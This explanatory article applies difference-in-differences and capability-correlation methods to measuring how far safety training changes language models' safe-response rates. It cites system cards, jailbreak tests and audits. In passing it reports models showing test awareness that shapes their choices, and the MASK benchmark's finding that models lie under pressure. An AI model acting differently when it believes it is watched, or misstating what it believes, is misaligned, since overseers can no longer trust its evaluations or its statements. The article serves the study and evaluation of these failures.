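# Difference-in-differences and related designs for measuring the effects of AI safety training

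## What safety training is, and why before-and-after scores can mislead

Safety training is meant to make a language model behave more safely, for instance by refusing to help with a crime or by not deceiving its users. Developers usually judge its success by giving the model a set of test prompts, measuring the share of safe answers, and comparing that share with the one an earlier model or version reached. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported results from its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to new training techniques.

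The two models differ in much else besides those techniques. How many of the 32.5 points came from safety training is a causal question of the kind economists and medical researchers have long worked on. One of their tools is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period. John Snow reasoned this way about cholera in 1850s London, where one water company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and a rival had not yet done so. Labour economists adopted the method in the 1970s to evaluate job-training programmes. Using it on a language model requires knowing what the treatment is and what the score measures, which are both harder to establish than they seem.

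### From pretraining to safety training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes at least two steps in the next stage, post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on curated prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer. In preference learning, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of response annotators prefer. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on the annotators'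 choices, then train the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward.

Safety training applies the same methods to harmful or borderline requests, with example answers, annotators or automatic graders that favour a safe response. Ideas of what a safe response looks like have changed. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5 (the document on testing that a developer publishes with a model) that models such as ChatGPT's had traditionally learned either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, which left them brittle when a prompt hid the user's purpose. OpenAI switched to "safe-completions", an approach that focuses on whether the output is safe. A count of refusals was once a fair measure of safety training, but it now misses part of what the training is meant to achieve.

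Safety training can take place throughout a model's development, rather than only at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and says that new protections for users under 18 were included in the general post-training. The "treatment" is then a set of many changes, so anyone who wants to measure its effect has to say which part they mean: all the safety data, one new technique, or a single round of training on one class of request.

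### How a safety score is made

Prompts, answers, a judge and a rate make up a safety score. The judge is a model or classifier that grades another model's answers. If $x_i$ is one of $n$ test prompts, $m(x_i)$ the model's answer to it, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge finds the answer safe and 0 when it does not, the safe-response rate is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i,\, m(x_i)\big).$$

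For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports how the model responded to harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Its "harmless response rate", the share of prompts to which the response did not facilitate the requested harm, was 94.67 percent.

That figure is for the model without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message. On the consumer site claude.ai, with its system prompt, the same model scored 99.53 percent. Unsafe answers fell from 5.33 percent to 0.47 percent, a factor of eleven, without any retraining. The ranking of models also changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent without the system prompt, ahead of Fable 5.1, and 98.54 percent on claude.ai, behind Fable 5.1.

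Scores also depend on how strict the judge is. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name a requested injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many answers of this type discouraged drug use but still counted against the model because they included procedural detail, and a more lenient judge would have scored them higher.

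The choice of prompts can also change the measured difference between models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples from a public jailbreak test if all its models had been consistently safe on them. This is a sensible way to keep a test informative, but it widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two models score 90 and 95 percent, and both always pass the same half of the prompts. Without that half, they score 80 and 90 percent, so the gap grows from 5 points to 10.

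A model can also reach a high rate by refusing everything, so developers report its refusal rate on harmless prompts too. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts without a system prompt and 0.34 percent of them on claude.ai, so in this case the gain in safety came with very little loss of helpfulness. Anthropic reports a margin of error of ±0.73 percentage points for the 94.67 percent figure, which covers chance variation but not the effects of the choice of prompt set, judge and configuration.

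### The treatment effect and the missing model

Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible decision. Frauen and colleagues carry the notation over to language models, writing $Y(a)$ for the outcome that would appear if developers set some choice to $a$. For safety training the choice is yes or no. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if the model, with its safety training, answers a given prompt safely, and 0 if it does not. Let $Y(0)$ be the same for that model without the safety training and with everything else about its development unchanged. The treatment effect on the prompt is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, and the average effect over a set of prompts,

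$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\,],$$

is a difference between two safe-response rates.

Testing the released model measures $Y(1)$, how it answers after safety training. It cannot measure $Y(0)$, how the model would have answered without that training, because nobody released that version for testing. Frauen and colleagues distinguish estimating an effect precisely from identifiability, which is whether the data and stated assumptions determine the effect at all. Testing the released model on ten times as many prompts would shrink the margin of error around $Y(1)$ but provide no information about $Y(0)$.

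Developers have stand-ins for the released model without its safety training. The weakest is the previous model, which may differ in almost everything. An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, is closer, but it also lacks any other training that came later. The "helpful-only" version that Anthropic keeps, which has no safeguards, may be closer still. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The score of a version without safety training estimates $Y(0)$, the score the released model would have had without that training, to the extent that the two models match in every other training step.

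Outside testers had something of this kind in late 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards against biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A general rise in capability is unlikely to explain the change, which happened within weeks and on one checkpoint. The figures of 59 and 91.5 percent for Sol and Astra come from different model generations, so the stand-in there may be far from $Y(0)$.

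The problem fits in one line. Writing "before" for the older model and "after" for the newer, the change that a developer reports is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(1)-Y_{\text{after}}(0)]}_{\text{effect of safety training}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)]}_{\text{what would have changed anyway}}.$$

A before-and-after score shows only the sum. (The formula takes the older model as the untreated one. If it had safety training of its own, as Sol did, the effect in question is that of the additional training.)

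### What else can move the score

A safe-response rate can rise for at least five reasons other than the safety training.

- Other training changed too. A new model usually brings new data and new post-training for coding, reasoning or style, and any of it can alter how the model treats a harmful request.
- Capability rose. A model that understands a disguised request better may see the harm in it with no extra safety training.
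- The judge changed. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards directly with new ones.
- The model recognised the test. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, with little or no estimate of how it altered behaviour.
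- The starting score was low by chance. When prompts enter a test because the old model failed them, some of those failures were bad luck, and the score would rise on a second attempt with no training at all.

When a test set consists of prompts that a model failed, the model's score on it can rise by chance alone. A model that answers any prompt safely nine times in ten will fail about 100 of 1,000 prompts asked once. If those 100 are kept as a "hard" set, the model's recorded score on them is zero, but it will score about 90 percent when asked them again. This is called regression to the mean. The rebound is smaller in practice because real prompts vary in difficulty, but some real benchmarks select prompts in a similar way. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Its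 fixed jailbreak tests use prompts from attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models, and the company says that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on them are to be expected. Scores on the jailbreak tests could differ between models even without chance, because an attack fitted to one model's weaknesses will often work less well on another.

If safety training itself made the model better at recognising tests, the resulting rise in its score would be a real effect of the training but would still mislead about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

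### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and makes other updates to the model in the same months. The developer then tests the old and new versions on requests for help with cyberattacks, which the refusal training targeted, and on requests for help with fraud, which it did not.

| Prompts | Safe before | Safe after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
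| Targeted | 70% | 88% | +18 points |
| Untargeted | 72% | 80% | +8 points |

The plain change on the targeted prompts is 18 points. But answers to the fraud requests improved by 8 points with no new training on fraud, so something else was pushing safe-response rates up. Difference-in-differences takes those 8 points as the measure of it:

$$(88-70)-(80-72)=18-8=10 \text{ points}.$$

The method estimates the missing $Y(0)$: without the cyberattack training, the new model would have answered an estimated 78 percent of the targeted prompts safely (the original 70 plus 8). The estimated effect of the training is the difference between 78 and 88, or 10 percentage points. Economists usually get the same number from a regression, which also gives a margin of error.

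The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the cyberattack training, the safe-response rate on the targeted prompts would have risen by as many points as the rate on the untargeted prompts did.

If that holds, anything that moved both sets equally cancels out, such as a more lenient judge or a general gain in capability. If it fails, the 10 points can be wrong in either direction. If the developer picked the targeted prompts because the old model failed them, their scores might have rebounded by 4 points more than the fraud prompts' scores even without the training, and the true effect would be 6. The training may also have affected the fraud prompts. If learning to refuse cyberattacks also made the model more likely to refuse fraud requests, and this accounted for 3 of the 8 points, the true effect would be 13.

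The extra subtraction also reduces precision, because the estimate now includes sampling error from four rates instead of two. With 200 prompts in each set, and treating all answers as independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±8 points for the plain change and ±11 for the difference-in-differences. The plain change of 18 points would therefore be statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference-in-differences estimate of 10 points would not. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the margin on the 10-point estimate shrinks to about ±5. Using the same prompts before and after training can often narrow these margins somewhat, because the difficulty of each prompt cancels out.

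### Four views on measuring the effect

Researchers and developers differ on how to infer the effect of safety training from a change in scores. Some think a safety measure should be independent of capability, so that a model cannot score better merely by becoming more able. Others think a well-chosen comparison group, like the fraud prompts above, can show what would have happened without the training and so isolate its effect. Advocates of controlled training experiments want developers to create the missing $Y(0)$ themselves, by training otherwise identical models with and without the safety training. Still others would start with the measurement, arguing that a difference between two scores has no clear meaning until someone has checked that the judge and the test measure the same thing before and after.

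## How recent papers and system cards report safety before and after

In most system cards, the "before" is an older model already available to the public. A few reports compare the same model with and without its safeguards, which gets closer to the missing $Y(0)$, though less close than it first appears. A separate problem is that research papers presenting safety tests typically give a rate with no margin of error.

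### Comparisons with an earlier release

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some from real use and some from human testers trying to provoke unsafe answers. OpenAI calls the result a Pareto improvement, a gain on one measure without a loss on another, because Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and also refused harmless ones less often. Astra therefore did not score better merely by refusing more of everything, but greater capability could have improved both scores without extra safety training.

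Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised the alignment section, partly to clarify which tests its staff had built after training. Developers cannot tune training to a test that does not exist yet, so a good score on a test built afterwards is better evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI also expanded its cautions to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Such revisions are not unusual. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 within two days of releasing it, changing the description of one set of results and the effort setting listed as the model's best on a capability benchmark. Comparisons of figures across cards should therefore state which version of each card they use.

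The size of a reported change also depends on which older model the developer picks for comparison. In the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema examined, an investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviews each transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief, and Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher. The share for Mythos 5.2 was 7 percentage points higher than for Opus 5.5, 8 higher than for Mythos 5.1 and 11 higher than for Opus 5. The cutoff also affects the result, because the share rises when a transcript moves from 5 to 6 but not when one moves from 6 to 10.

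Anthropic does not always compare a new model with its direct predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the same system card, quotes a biology exercise in which Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 rather than Mythos 5.1. In July 2026, Anthropic compared the overall capability of the new Claude Opus 5 with that of Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model already on sale. Each choice may suit its purpose, but a reader who wants to follow one safety score from release to release will find that the baseline changes.

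Even with a fixed baseline, outsiders cannot adjust for other changes in training between two models, because at present only the developer knows what those changes were. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### One model with and without its safeguards

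Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, ask developers to publish two sets of results for each model. A "pre-mitigation" model has no safeguards and refuses nothing. A "post-mitigation" model has safety training, input and output filters, or both. Pre-mitigation results estimate what someone could do after getting around the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, training it further or stealing its weights. Post-mitigation results estimate what the same person could do through the ordinary product.

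Bowen and colleagues reviewed six developers, covering models from 2024, and found that only OpenAI compared in detail the versions from before and after safeguards were added. Its system card for the reasoning model o1 gave metrics and methods for tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for such dangers and reported whether they had crossed set thresholds, but it gave no matching results for the finished models and did not define "low-refusal". Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but did not say how often, and it tested only the finished model for dangerous capabilities. Bowen and colleagues found this omission especially worrying because Google also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on data of their choosing, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

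Meta's disclosures were harder to interpret. Meta published one sentence on weapons, which reported no meaningful uplift for malicious users of Llama 3.1 but did not say which version it had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta said it ran some tests "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused some requests. Alibaba published a brief table of how often its finished Qwen2 model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek's card for its V3 model included no safety evaluation.

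This narrative review, part of a position paper, used no coding scheme or second reader. It documents what six companies had disclosed at one point in time, and reporting has since changed in places. For example, Bowen and colleagues observed that independent evaluators worked mostly with finished models through the public interface, but SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra variants in late 2026 went beyond that.

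A pre-mitigation model in this sense differs somewhat from the model that $Y(0)$ describes. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier checkpoint without mitigations, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. The developer must then build a helpful-only version, but training a model to comply with everything is itself a treatment. Suppose a finished model answers 95 percent of harmful requests safely, and would have answered 20 percent safely without safety training because it had picked up some reluctance from ordinary text. The effect of the safety training is 75 percentage points, but a comparison with a helpful-only version that complies with every request would give 95. Leftover refusals of the kind in Meta's tests lower the estimate. If the "unguarded" version still answered 40 percent safely, the apparent effect would be only 55 points.

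Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable that let the company offer it to everyone. Any difference between their scores therefore measures the effect of the extra safeguards, not the effect of safety training. Both versions start from the same trained model, so whatever that training contributed cancels out in the subtraction.

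The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Report | What the developer compares | What a difference would reflect | Reported alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Everything that changed between the models | Needless refusals |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | Everything that changed between the models | Refusals of harmless prompts; a margin of error |
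| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | The same model with and without the claude.ai system prompt | The system prompt and other differences in the setting | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 audits (2026), in cheema | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Everything that changed between the models | Little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 biology exercise (2026), in Mowshowitz | Opus 5.5 | Everything that changed between the models | Participants' own judgements |
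| OpenAI o1, in Bowen and colleagues | The same model before and after mitigation | All mitigations together | Metrics and methods for weapons-related tasks |
| Claude 3 and 3.5, in Bowen and colleagues | No pair: a "low-refusal" version only | – | Whether the model crossed capability thresholds |
| Gemini 1.5, in Bowen and colleagues | Earlier models, in words only | Everything that changed between the models | No refusal rates |

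None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. The o1 system card comes closest, but its "after" version combines safety training with every other mitigation. Each comparison also uses finished models, each produced by one main training run, so a margin of error computed from test prompts cannot include the variation between training seeds.

A developer can keep the test constant more easily within one system card than across cards, because it can run the old and new models on the same prompts, with the same judge, on the same day. OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores from different cards directly.

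### Two entries in detail

The Fable 5.1 card allows a calculation that most others do not, because Anthropic tested two models in two settings. From Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the harmless response rate changed by

$$94.67-96.34=-1.67 \text{ points without the system prompt},$$
$$99.53-98.54=+0.99 \text{ points on claude.ai}.$$

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The 94.67 percent score has a margin of ±0.73 points. If the other three scores are based on about as many answers, the margins on the two differences are roughly ±0.95 and ±0.45 points, and each difference is larger than its margin.

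Moving to claude.ai raised Fable 5.1's score by 4.86 points and Opus 5's by 2.20. The gap of 2.66 points between these gains is a difference-in-differences, but the treatment is the move to claude.ai. It reflects how well each model works with the product's instructions and safeguards. This may be useful to know, since customers building on the bare model face the comparison without those instructions and safeguards, while people chatting on the website face the comparison with them.

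The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 measures a different kind of outcome, where a higher number means more danger. Participants used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

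The treatment is access to Mythos 5.2, and the 15 days is an expert estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. A trial would have measured this counterfactual by giving the same task to teams without the model. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days therefore depends on how consistent the graders were between the two exercises. The samples are also small. Thirteen out of 16 is 81 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 57 to 93 percent. Anthropic also noted that teams had serious operational problems that were not necessarily due to the model's abilities, so the exercise may partly have measured the software around the model.

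The two entries have opposite strengths as evidence about safety training. The Fable 5.1 figures have a defined outcome, many prompts and a margin of error, but they compare whole models and whole products. The biology exercise has a clear counterfactual, but nobody observed the outcome on one side of the comparison.

### What surveys of the research literature found

Academic papers have generally done no better than system cards on statistics. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 16 percent, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, not the effects of any training. It is still relevant to before-and-after scores, because readers of most of these articles could not check whether a gap between two models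 was due to chance.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks for the risks each one covers, how it quantifies them, and how it relates to real-world harm. In 166 (79 percent), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate of the same form as $S$, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a benchmark that ignores severity, a model that stops giving out lock-picking tips could show the same improvement as one that stops giving out nerve-agent recipes.

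The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of risks. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 test predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five deal with problems that machine-learning researchers know well but rarely treat as safety issues, and two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. Developers can train models on the same published risks, so a higher score on a fixed benchmark may show little more than that the training covered those risks. Only 72 of the benchmarks state plainly which risks they leave out.

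Yu and colleagues also object to giving every category of harm the same weight. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. It refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm, a category that makes up about 0.05 percent of real queries in the paper's data. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by the category's prevalence gives an estimated exposure of $0.022\times 0.0005$, or about one query in 90,000. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8 percent and the prevalence 5.93 percent, which gives about one query in 110. (The paper prints a smaller figure, roughly one in 830, which does not follow from its formula.) Estimated exposure therefore differs by a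 factor of about 800 between the two categories, although the refusal rates differ by 13 points.

The calculation assumes that people's real requests in a category are as hard to handle as the test prompts, but many will be milder. It also ignores severity, and one failure on self-harm may do more damage than many on sexual content. Even so, a change in the average safe-response rate is a poor measure of the change in harm, because raising the refusal rate by one percentage point on sexual content would affect over a hundred times as many queries as the same increase on self-harm.

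Safety results are also hard to compare between developers. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey of 373 studies that organisations use different protocols, judges, assumptions about the attacker and attempt budgets (the number of tries an attacker gets). If an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time and each try is independent, a model looks 95 percent safe when tested once per request, but only about 60 percent safe when tested ten times per request if one success counts as a failure by the model ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$). A company that moved from one attempt to ten between two releases could therefore report a large drop in safety even if the model had not changed.

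Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can barely distinguish them. Safety benchmarks in system cards are often saturated in this way. A model at 99.53 percent can gain less than half a percentage point, so even an excellent new training method could barely raise its score.

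None of these counts covers papers about safety methods. The only figures for those papers come from a pilot by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, who coded ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. Four of the papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about models' inner workings and one about robustness. Navaie did all the coding alone, following a preregistered protocol that calls for at least 30 papers and a second coder. That larger study is still in progress.

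| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |

Navaie puts most weight on the last row. None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, and Navaie argues that even the top of the interval, 27.8 percent, shows the practice cannot be common. That holds if the ten papers represent the field and the coding has no errors, but a pilot with one coder cannot establish either condition. The evidence is weaker still for papers on training methods. None of the four papers on human feedback met the marker, but that result is compatible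 with a true rate as high as 49 percent. The marker also depends on what a paper cites, so it misses any replication published later.

The 9 out of 10 for discussing uncertainty measures something different from the 16 percent that Bean and colleagues found for statistical tests and uncertainty estimates. A substantive section on limitations was enough to meet Navaie's marker, and in a separate audit of eight alignment papers Navaie found almost no structured or quantified statements of the remaining risk. Researchers in this field readily write that their results are uncertain but seldom quantify that uncertainty.

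### What a system card is for

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they write system cards to accompany release decisions, not to estimate causal effects. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, for example, Anthropic starts from its earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. If those findings are right, releasing Opus 5 should add little to existing risk.

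A released model is the right comparison for that argument, because the decision depends only on how the finished model will behave, which is $Y(1)$ in potential-outcomes notation. It does not matter whether the model's safe answers come from safety training, greater capability or a system prompt, as long as whatever produces them stays in place after release.

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the unguarded version has dangerous capabilities and whether the finished version reliably refuses dangerous requests. A model with no dangerous capabilities and weak refusals may be safe to release now, but its weak refusals are a warning about the next, more capable model. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be safe behind a company's own interface but not as a download, because users can then remove the refusals. Readers can't tell these two kinds of model apart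 reliably from the finished model's safety score alone, so there is a case for publishing both results even for readers who care only about the release decision.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the decision because Anthropic has no clear rule for when results cross a threshold. The numbers rise with each card, and Anthropic then judges whether they have crossed one. For biology, Mowshowitz could not tell what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, disagreed about one for autonomy, and thought the process leads to good decisions most of the time. A better causal estimate would not supply the missing rule.

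The defence does not apply when a card makes a causal claim. OpenAI credited new training techniques with Astra's higher score on cybersecurity jailbreaks, but comparing two whole models cannot show that those techniques caused the increase. Developers also need to know the causal effect of a round of safety training to decide whether to repeat, extend or drop it, even though they can decide whether to release a model without knowing that effect.

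Companies also have reasons to withhold results, since a detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards may help people misuse it. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some secrecy. They propose that developers give the full methods and results to government bodies and publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. They found legislators divided on whether to require results from both before and after mitigations. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require both. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did ask developers to compare a model's assessed risk with and without mitigations, though its drafters were still revising the text when Bowen and colleagues wrote. This comparison would show the combined effect of all the safeguards. Isolating the effect of safety training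 would also require testing a version of the model with the filters in place but without the training.

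## The view that safety measures should be independent of capability

Outsiders can rarely test a released model without its safety training. Supporters of capability-independent measures propose checking whether a safety score rises whenever models get better at everything else, which requires only the scores of finished models. If it does, a developer could raise the score by training a larger model on more data, so a higher score in the next release is not evidence that safety work succeeded.

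Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave this argument its best-known form in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They want researchers to show differential progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. They recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not rise with capability. Another argument is that commercial pressure will shrink any problem that shrinks as models improve, so safety researchers should spend their limited time and computing power on the problems that remain.

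Claims that models are becoming safer as they become more capable are still common. Windows on Theory's blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents as good news that alignment has improved with capability on several measures. The same upward trend could appear because safety training has improved in step with capability or because the measures reward capability itself.

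### From a table of scores to a capability correlation

The method in *Safetywashing* has three steps. Ren and colleagues first put the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks into a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The twelve benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

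They then reduced each model's row to one number. Principal component analysis finds the weights $w_1,\dots,w_b$ (with squares summing to 1) that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. Model $i$'s total is its capability score:

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j B_{ij}.$$

Across the 26 chat models in the 2024 study, this single number captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the twelve sets of scores. On a newer collection of benchmarks, the equivalent number, the first component, captures only about half of the variance, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

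The last step is a Spearman rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark. It compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between them. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences between ranks sum to 4, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1-24/120=0.8$, which Ren and colleagues would report as 80 percent. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

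| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral wrongs | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides alike for different social groups | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
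| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, behaved much like capability tests. *PropensityBench*, discussed below, uses the successor to Chatbot Arena as its measure of capability.

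The negative correlations also affect how to interpret before-and-after scores. More capable models were more sycophantic in this panel. If that pattern holds for a new release, its score would have fallen without safety training, so the plain difference between old and new scores understates what the training achieved. A measure with a strong negative correlation therefore protects against safetywashing, even though it is not independent of capability.

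With only 26 models, the 40 percent cutoff doesn't reliably classify benchmarks in the middle of the table. If we treat the models as independent, the 95 percent interval around Discrim-Eval's 33 percent runs from about −6 to 64 percent, so the benchmark could belong on either side of the cutoff. TruthfulQA's interval, from about 62 to 91 percent, is entirely above it.

### Building a measure that does not reward capability

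Calibration shows how the choice of formula can let capability in. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. The Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_C-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

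where $C$ is the stated confidence and $p_C$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Take a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is $0+0.6\times0.4=0.24$. A second model is right 90 percent of the time but always states 99 percent. It is overconfident, yet its score is $0.0081+0.09\approx0.098$, which is much better. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 95.5 percent with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used the root of the calibration term alone, the correlation fell to 20.1 percent.

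The Brier score is less of a problem when a researcher compares two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then changes little. Ren and colleagues considered relying on a rule that researchers hold the model constant and vary only the safety method. They rejected it as too weak because researchers had gradually stopped following similar rules in earlier image recognition work, and they preferred measures with the control built in.

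In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to build a measure of honesty that is independent of capability. They put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate a fact, such as drafting a press statement, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not that belief was true. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty.

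The honesty score still depends partly on capability, because it is the share of questions on which the model does not lie, and a model can't lie where it has no consistent belief. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs on 50 percent of the questions and a strong model on 90 percent, and each lies on 40 percent of the questions where it has a belief. The weak model then lies on 20 percent of all questions and the strong model on 36 percent, although they are equally prone to lying. This may explain some of the negative correlation.

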